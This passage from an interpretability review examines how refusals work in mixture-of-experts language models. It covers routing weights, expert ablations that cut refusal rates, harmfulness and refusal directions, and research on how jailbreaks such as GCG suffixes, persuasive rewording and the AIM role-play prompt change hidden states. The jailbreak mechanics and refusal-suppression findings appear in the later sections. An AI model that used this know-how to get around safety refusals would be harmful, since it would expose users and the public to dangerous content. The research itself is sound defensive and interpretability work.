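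Routing depended more on the request than on whether the model refused or complied. The number of common experts shows this clearly in gpt-oss and DeepSeek. In Qwen3, the two counts are close (7.18 and 6.71), so the contrast depends on the divergence.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to make the model refuse coding and translation requests by adding a prefix to them. Requests with and without the prefix shared 7.04 of their top 8 experts for coding and 7.68 for translation, while coding and translation requests with the same prefix shared only 2.93. This supports their view that routing follows topic, though they don't report how often the prefix produced a refusal.

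The divergences in the forced-reply test are surprisingly small. Zhang and colleagues compared the two replies position by position. A refusal and a compliant answer usually have different words at the same position, and other studies found that different words often go to different experts, particularly in the first layers. The appendix includes neither the replies nor the number of requests, so it is hard to tell why the routing was so similar.

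The test also leaves out how the model chooses the first token of its reply. It predicts that token from the last token of the prompt, and the prompt and its routing were the same in both cases. Zhang and colleagues compared only the tokens after that point. Their result is evidence that the model doesn't use a separate set of experts to process refusals, but it can't show whether routing on the prompt influences the decision to start one.

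A few experts could still have a large effect even when the overall overlap is high. In Qwen3, an overlap of 7.18 out of 8 means that an average of 0.82 experts differ per layer, or about 39 over 48 layers. *SAFEx* lowered Qwen3's refusal rate by 22 points by switching off only 12 experts. In gpt-oss-20b, which *SAFEx* didn't test, an overlap of 7.92 means that only about 2 experts differ over 24 layers, which leaves much less room for such a group.

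### How the same route can lead to different answers

Routing determines which experts process a token, but each expert's output also depends on the hidden state it receives. A simplified hidden state might contain one number for the topic and one for intent, with 1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. The router uses only the topic, while the expert outputs four times the intent if it is positive and zero otherwise:

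| Request | Topic | Intent | Expert's weight | Push towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to poison someone | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 |
| How to treat someone for poisoning | 3 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0 = 0 |

The same expert has the same weight in both cases, but it promotes a refusal only in the first. Ye and colleagues' decomposition shows that this is possible in real models, because most directions in a hidden state have no effect on the choice of experts at that layer but can still affect what the experts compute. The routing is unlikely to stay identical throughout the model, since a different output in one layer may change which experts are chosen in a later one.

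A model that samples its first token at random may refuse the same prompt half the time, even though the routing on the prompt is the same every time. The routing may help set the probability of a refusal, but it can't explain why one attempt produced a refusal and the next did not.

### Whether routing points to the refusal signal

If differences in routing identify the experts that drive refusals, those experts' outputs should carry a strong refusal signal. Marbut and colleagues tested this in gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and OLMoE. They estimated a direction associated with refusal from each expert's output and measured how much changing the model along that direction reduced refusals. They also compared experts whose routing differed greatly between benign and harmful inputs with random experts whose routing did not, which the studies that switched experts off or favoured them had not done.

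The table gives the average share of 25 harmful prompts that the model answered after the change. A higher figure means the expert's direction had a stronger effect on refusals. The p-value is for a test of whether the experts with large gaps had a stronger effect than the random ones.

| Model | Safety instructions | Experts with large gaps | Random experts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 32% | 12% | below 0.01 |
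| gpt-oss-20b | Brief | 20% | 10% | below 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Longer | 19% | 13% | 0.02 |
| Mixtral | None | 25% | 23% | 0.20 |
| Mixtral | Brief | 4% | 21% | 1.00 |
| Mixtral | Longer | 6% | 13% | 1.00 |
| OLMoE | None | 27% | 28% | 0.74 |
| OLMoE | Brief | 33% | 27% | 0.23 |
| OLMoE | Longer | 41% | 41% | 0.35 |

A large gap helped to find influential experts only in gpt-oss-20b. In Mixtral with safety instructions, randomly chosen experts did better than those with large gaps. OLMoE is a weaker test because, on another set of harmful prompts, it answered 35–64% of them without any change. Across all experts, the correlation between the gap and the effect on refusals ranged from −0.35 to 0.32.

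These results count against one measure of routing, the share of the last five prompt tokens for which an expert ranked first. Marbut and colleagues suggest that this measure may find experts that detect harmful requests, while the refusal direction depends more on experts that help produce the reply. A measure taken on reply tokens, like SteerMoE's, might agree better with the refusal signal.

The experts did carry much of that signal. When Marbut and colleagues could choose any layer and token position, the direction from a single expert had on average 78% of the effect of the best direction from a layer's full output. When they had to use the same layer and position as that best direction, the figure fell to 54% for one expert and 61% for all the layer's experts together.

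Part of the difference exists because the layer's full output also includes the hidden state that bypasses the experts. That state contains the output of the attention block and of all earlier layers, and the layer's router doesn't affect it. Without safety instructions, the two measurements at the fixed position averaged 76% of the full effect, but with them they averaged about half. Marbut and colleagues suggest that refusals learned in training depend more on the experts, while refusals prompted by instructions depend more on attention. They didn't measure the attention block separately, so this remains a hypothesis.

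To test the router's role directly, a researcher could give the model a harmless request but impose the experts and weights from a closely matched harmful request at every layer. If the model began to refuse, the routing alone would be enough to cause a refusal. Any borrowed routing could disturb the reply, so the researcher would also impose the routing of a different harmless request for comparison.

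## Whether routing weights reveal the model's reasoning

Du and colleagues present MoGU's routing weights as insight into a model's internal decision-making. A difference in weights reveals the reason for an answer only if four claims hold, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Added router (MoGU) | Expert router |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights differ between benign and harmful inputs | A difference larger than chance would produce | Well supported | Supported for a minority of experts in some models |
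| The difference reflects harmfulness | The difference remains when wording, topic and format match | Partly supported, since the routers learned from labelled requests | Weakly supported |
| The model uses the difference | Changing the weights changes the reply | Supported for the defended model, but the original model has no router | Supported for some groups of experts |
| The difference is the reason for a particular answer | Changing only what moved the weights changes that answer | Not shown | Not shown |

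Researchers can easily mistake evidence for one claim for evidence for the next. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) studied how language models handle politically sensitive topics. Probes separated sensitive from ordinary prompts with 100% accuracy, but so did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. On a category left out of training, the real probes kept 91–100% accuracy, while the shuffled-label probes fell to chance. Yet detecting the topic didn't determine the reply. Of four models that all detected it, one refused, one repeated state-aligned propaganda, one gave the facts and one made up an unrelated story.

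Frank also found that a component's direct contribution does not reliably indicate its influence. In Qwen3-8B, one attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) and the later heads that amplified its signal supplied less than 1% of the direct push towards refusal. But switching off the first head weakened five of the six later heads by 5–26%. Replacing its output with its output on a matched ordinary prompt lowered the refusal signal by 1.1%, a small effect but more than chance would produce. A small routing weight could also matter through its effect on later layers.

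### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model may recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it, or refuse a request that it doesn't treat as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for this distinction in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. It compares hidden states at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the fixed template text that follows.

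When Zhao and colleagues removed the closing template text, the share of harmful requests that the models refused fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2.

For each model, they then computed separate average hidden states for harmful requests it refused and harmless requests it answered. The informative cases were the harmful requests that the model answered and the harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, the hidden states in both cases mostly lay closer to the average that matched whether the request was harmful. At the last template token, they lay closer to the one that matched whether the model refused.

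To test cause and effect, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the request's last token and a refusal direction from the template's last token. Adding the harmfulness direction to the hidden states of harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of the time, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100% of the time. To separate the two effects, they asked the model whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed Qwen2's answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

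The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing because the same change produced refusals in one task and "Certainly" in the other. The result for the refusal direction is less convincing because "No" resembles a refusal. That direction could have raised the model's estimate of harm while also making it more likely to write "No". Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would avoid this problem.

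In Llama 2, the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, which means they are almost perpendicular. MoGU's training didn't separate harmfulness from refusal, so its routers could respond to either or to both. Suppose a router's score for the unwilling responder is 2 × harm + 2 × refusal − 2, where each signal is 0 or 1:

| Request | Harm signal | Refusal signal | Unwilling weight |
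|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, heading for refusal | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Harmful, heading for an answer | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Harmless, heading for refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Harmless, heading for an answer | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

A weight of 0.50 has opposite causes in the two middle rows. Recording the weights at both of Zhao and colleagues' positions might tell these causes apart. A high unwilling weight on the request's last token and a low one on the template's last token would fit a model that recognised the harm but wasn't going to refuse.

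### What jailbreaks change in the hidden states

A jailbreak might make the model represent a harmful request as harmless, or it might prevent the refusal even though the model still represents the request as harmful, and there is evidence for both.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) tested 26 types of jailbreak on seven models, using 352 harmful prompts. They computed a harmfulness direction by comparing these prompts with harmless rewrites that kept most of the words. Successful jailbreaks made the hidden states at the end of the prompt less similar to this direction. The effect was strong in Vicuna 13B but much weaker in MPT 7B.

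They also measured how each type of jailbreak changed the hidden state on average, and called the result a jailbreak vector. Subtracting one type's vector while the model processed jailbreaks that had previously succeeded usually restored the refusal, even for other types. If jailbreaks worked only by lowering the harm signal, a vector without its harmfulness component should have no such effect. The table gives the percentage of these jailbreaks that still succeeded after each subtraction:

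| Model | Jailbreak vector | Same vector without harmfulness | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5 | 35.4 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1 | 35.4 | 57.2 |

Removing the harmfulness component made the vectors much less effective in every model except MPT, but they still worked better than random vectors. (The two figures of 35.4 also have identical standard deviations, so one may be a copying error.) These jailbreaks therefore seem to work largely, but not entirely, by lowering the harm signal. The size of the drop didn't predict success. Requests for poems lowered the signal more than most jailbreaks did, but succeeded only 33% of the time against Vicuna 13B, compared with 97% for a role-play prompt called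 AIM.

Part of the drop may reflect refusal rather than harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues list an earlier version of Ball and colleagues' study among those that measured hidden states at token positions where they mainly reflect refusal. When Ball and colleagues instead computed the direction from all the prompt's tokens, the drop remained but was smaller in every model except MPT.

In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) used a much larger sample of 32,507 prompts, including seven kinds of jailbreak, but tested only one model, Vicuna 7B. They argue that small samples had misled earlier researchers. In one earlier set-up, with 100 prompts of each type, most jailbreaks fell on the benign side of a line drawn through the first layer's hidden states. With 5,000 benign and 5,000 harmful prompts, about half of the jailbreaks fell on the harmful side.

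In Gao and colleagues' analysis, jailbreaks resembled neither benign nor plain harmful prompts. Fewer than 40% of the jailbreaks' hidden states lay inside the region that plain harmful prompts occupied, which they call the safety boundary. To test whether leaving this region weakens refusals, they shifted the hidden states of harmful prompts in random directions. The model resisted over 99% of the prompts without a shift, but resistance dropped sharply when the shift at the first layer reached a length of 10 to 20. However, a large random shift could disrupt refusals without making a request look less harmful. Their defence, which pulls extreme values back towards the layer's average, is better evidence that the jailbreaks' unusual hidden states matter. They report that it stopped over 98% of attacks on average.

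By contrast, Liu and colleagues describe a "recognition–enforcement gap", in which the model complies even though its hidden states carry signs of harm. They compared a detector trained on these states with the model's own judgement when asked about the same prompts. On I2P, a collection of prompts about nudity, violence, hate and self-harm, Qwen2.5-7B judged 28.1% of prompts correctly and the detector 88.0%. The detector may have learned to use information that the model doesn't use, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that the model relies on it.

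When a prefix was added to a harmful prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states stayed closer to those of the original prompt (an average distance of 0.09) than to those of a matched benign prompt (0.22). This may partly reflect shared wording, because the altered prompt contains the original one.

Zhao and colleagues have the most direct evidence that recognition can survive, because they tested only jailbreaks that had worked. They classified a prompt as harmful if its last token was, on average over the layers, closer to the harmful examples than to the harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of successful jailbreaks that this rule still classified as harmful:

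| Model | Near-gibberish suffix (GCG) | Persuasive rewording | Jailbreak template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 |

The rule correctly classified 78.5–100% of the harmless requests that the models had refused, so it wasn't simply labeling everything harmful. Similarly, after fine-tuning on 50 to 400 examples of compliance, the models answered new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores barely changed.

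The two sides are therefore compatible. Persuasion often lowers the harm signal, perhaps because the rewording changes what the request appears to be for. Suffixes usually leave it in place, while the effect of templates depends on the model.

A jailbreak may leave the refusal signal in place. *JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, identifies one attention head in Llama 2 7B that promotes refusal and another that promotes compliance. It scales each head's activity so that 1 is the head's average on the prompts that normally activate it. On GCG prompts, the refusal head measured 1.00 and the compliance head 0.98, so the refusal signal was intact but the compliance signal was also strong. On ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and places it inside another task, the refusal head fell to 0.38 while the compliance head measured 1.00. It isn't clear whether the jailbreak figures include failed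 attacks, which would make the refusal head look more active.

### What a high refusal weight beside a harmful answer means

These findings suggest what an added router would show when a jailbreak succeeds, depending on which signal the router had learned to detect:

| What the jailbreak does | Unwilling weight if the router detects harm | Unwilling weight if the router detects refusal |
|---|---|---|
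| Hides the harm | Low | Low |
| Leaves the harm signal but removes the refusal signal | High | Low |
| Leaves both signals but adds a stronger push to comply | High | High |

When the model gives a harmful answer, a low unwilling weight is hard to interpret because it fits all but one of the table's possible explanations for a suppressed signal, and it can also mean that the router itself failed. A high unwilling weight shows that the failure happened after the router, so training the router more would be unlikely to help.

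The same combination also counts against treating the weight as the reason for the answer, because the model complied despite a high unwilling weight. The weight could still be useful as a warning. If harmless prompts in jailbreak formats don't also produce high unwilling weights, a developer could block replies when that weight is high, much as Zhao and colleagues use their harmfulness score to detect jailbreaks.

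Expert routers have no built-in category for refusal. The nearest equivalent is an expert that the router selects more often in safe replies, as in Fayyaz and colleagues' experiments.

### The debate over attention weights

In 2019, researchers had a similar argument about attention. Many text classifiers of the time read a passage with a recurrent network, which processes words in order, and gave each word a weight. The classifier based its prediction on the weighted sum of the words' hidden states, and researchers often attributed the prediction to the words with the largest weights.

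Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that substantially different weights should produce a different prediction. In most of their tests, neither was true. The average rank correlation between attention and gradient-based importance ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 in recurrent models, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

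For one negative film review, the model's original attention weights emphasised "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave essentially the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. In some cases, such as medical records that the model classified as showing diabetes, a few words were strong evidence, and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

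Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the model would not have produced the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text and inserted them into an already trained model, which broke the link between the attention component and the layers trained with it. Finding another set of weights also doesn't prove that the original set explains nothing. When a model makes a single yes-or-no prediction from a 179-word passage, many combinations of weights can give the same result.

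They proposed tests that made the question more specific:

- Fix all the weights at the same value and retrain. If performance hardly drops, the weights can't explain much. On a task of telling hockey from baseball posts, the F1 score fell only from 0.942 to 0.934, but on diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- Retrain the model from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary without any deliberate change.
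- Give the weights to a simpler model that sees each word without its context. On diabetes, this model scored 0.753 with the original attention weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained whole models to produce different weights with similar predictions. When used in the simpler model, these weights scored only 0.503 on diabetes, but on classifying anaemia they scored 0.932, about the same as the original weights (0.931). The original weights therefore contained useful information on some tasks, but other weights could also support the prediction.

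### Which objections apply to routers

The objection that different weights can produce the same result applies fully to MoGU. In Llama 2, it produces 32 pairs of weights per token, while a reply either counts as a refusal or doesn't. Many settings of those weights would lead to the same refusal, so no single pattern is the only possible explanation.

Jain and Wallace suspected that attention weights misled readers because a word's hidden state already contained information from other words. In models that simply averaged the words, attention agreed much better with gradients, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.84. Routers also read hidden states that mix information between words, so a high unwilling weight on a word doesn't show that the word itself caused it.

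But a routing weight shows more directly which sub-network processed a token. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) confirms, to within rounding error, that expert layers in two Granite models add their weighted output to the hidden state. An expert that the router didn't select therefore contributed nothing at that layer and token. Jain and Wallace themselves saw more promise in attention that selects a few inputs and ignores the rest, because the selected inputs are then responsible for the output by construction. Even so, an unselected expert may have processed an earlier token whose information reached the current one through attention.

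Routing weights multiply vectors inside the model, as attention weights do, but that alone doesn't mean they explain its reasoning. A shift towards MoGU's unwilling responder is easier to interpret than a shift from expert 12 to expert 19, because researchers trained MoGU's two options for known behaviours.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence, that the weights were trained together with the rest of the model, applies to ordinary mixture-of-experts models and largely to MoGU V2. It is weaker for the original MoGU because Du and colleagues froze everything else before training the routers, so the rest of that model was not trained to use the weights it receives.

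Their tests are easy to adapt to MoGU. A researcher could fix both routing weights at 0.5 for every input and check whether the defence gets worse. If it doesn't, differences in the weights explain little about the defence. The researcher could also train the routers from several random starting points to see whether a pattern, such as high unwilling weights in layer 20, recurs or is an accident of one run.

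### The case for reading the weights

The model computes routing weights in every forward pass through its routers, so recording them requires no extra classifier or second run. The weights are also exact, unlike a probe's estimate of what a hidden state contains, because each is the number by which the layer multiplied a sub-network's output. They are therefore part of the computation itself, which a model's written account of why it refused could get wrong.

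Software already makes routing records easy to inspect. *MixtureKit* (2025) colours each token by its dominant expert and shows each expert's average weight over the selected layers. The average makes sense if, for example, expert 3 comes from the same source model in every layer, which is possible because MixtureKit builds models from existing ones. In most mixture-of-experts models, experts with the same number in different layers have no special relation, so averaging their weights would combine unrelated quantities.

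These advantages may be enough for monitoring. A developer can use the weights to check whether an input is unusual, or whether fine-tuning has changed the routing, without knowing what caused the weights.

### One number per option

An explanation has to identify what moved the weight, and the weight alone can't do that. In an invented example, two requests receive the same unwilling weight for different reasons:

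| Part of the router's score | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Harmful intent | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Jailbreak format | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Unwilling weight | 0.88 | 0.88 |

With MoGU, researchers could recover part of this information. The router's input is a sum of value vectors from the current and earlier tokens, and its score is linear in that input, so the score splits exactly into one part per token position, plus a constant. In the first layer, each part depends only on one token and how much attention it receives. In later layers, the value vectors already mix information from several tokens, so the split is still exact, but its parts can't be attributed to individual words.

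Lasy and colleagues developed RouterInterp, a method for interpreting expert routers. For each expert, it selects the features with the largest estimated effect on the router's choice, then collects text in which the feature and the expert are both active, along with contrasting examples. A language model uses these to write a description of the expert. They found that several features together made the routing understandable. Such a description helps explain why the router chose an expert, but not what the expert did next or why the model refused.

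*Beyond Routing* (2026), a study of image models, measures the router's score and the size of the expert's response separately for 1,854 images, then tests how well 66 attributes derived from human judgements predict each measurement. The same approach could show whether an input's harmfulness affects which expert a language model selects, how strongly that expert responds, or both.

*Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* (2026) combines routing weights with explanations of individual experts. Its model represents a program as a graph and uses several experts to decide whether the program is malicious. For each selected expert, the method estimates how important each connection in the graph was and multiplies that by the expert's routing weight, then adds the results across experts. If two experts have routing weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and a connection's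 importance scores are 0.2 for the first and 0.9 for the second, its combined score is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41.

This formula treats the routing weights as fixed, so it can miss inputs that matter because they change the routing. Suppose an expert always outputs 5, but a connection raises the expert's routing weight from 0.1 to 0.9. The expert's importance score for the connection is 0 because its output never changes, yet the connection raises the expert's contribution from 0.5 to 4.5. A faithful explanation has to include how an input changes both each expert's output and the routing weights.

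Researchers could test the second part directly on a refusal. They would identify a feature that raised the unwilling weight, such as harmful intent, and remove it from the router's input while leaving the rest of the model's hidden states unchanged. If the model then answered the request, but still refused when they removed other features of similar size instead, that would be evidence that harmful intent caused the refusal by changing the routing.
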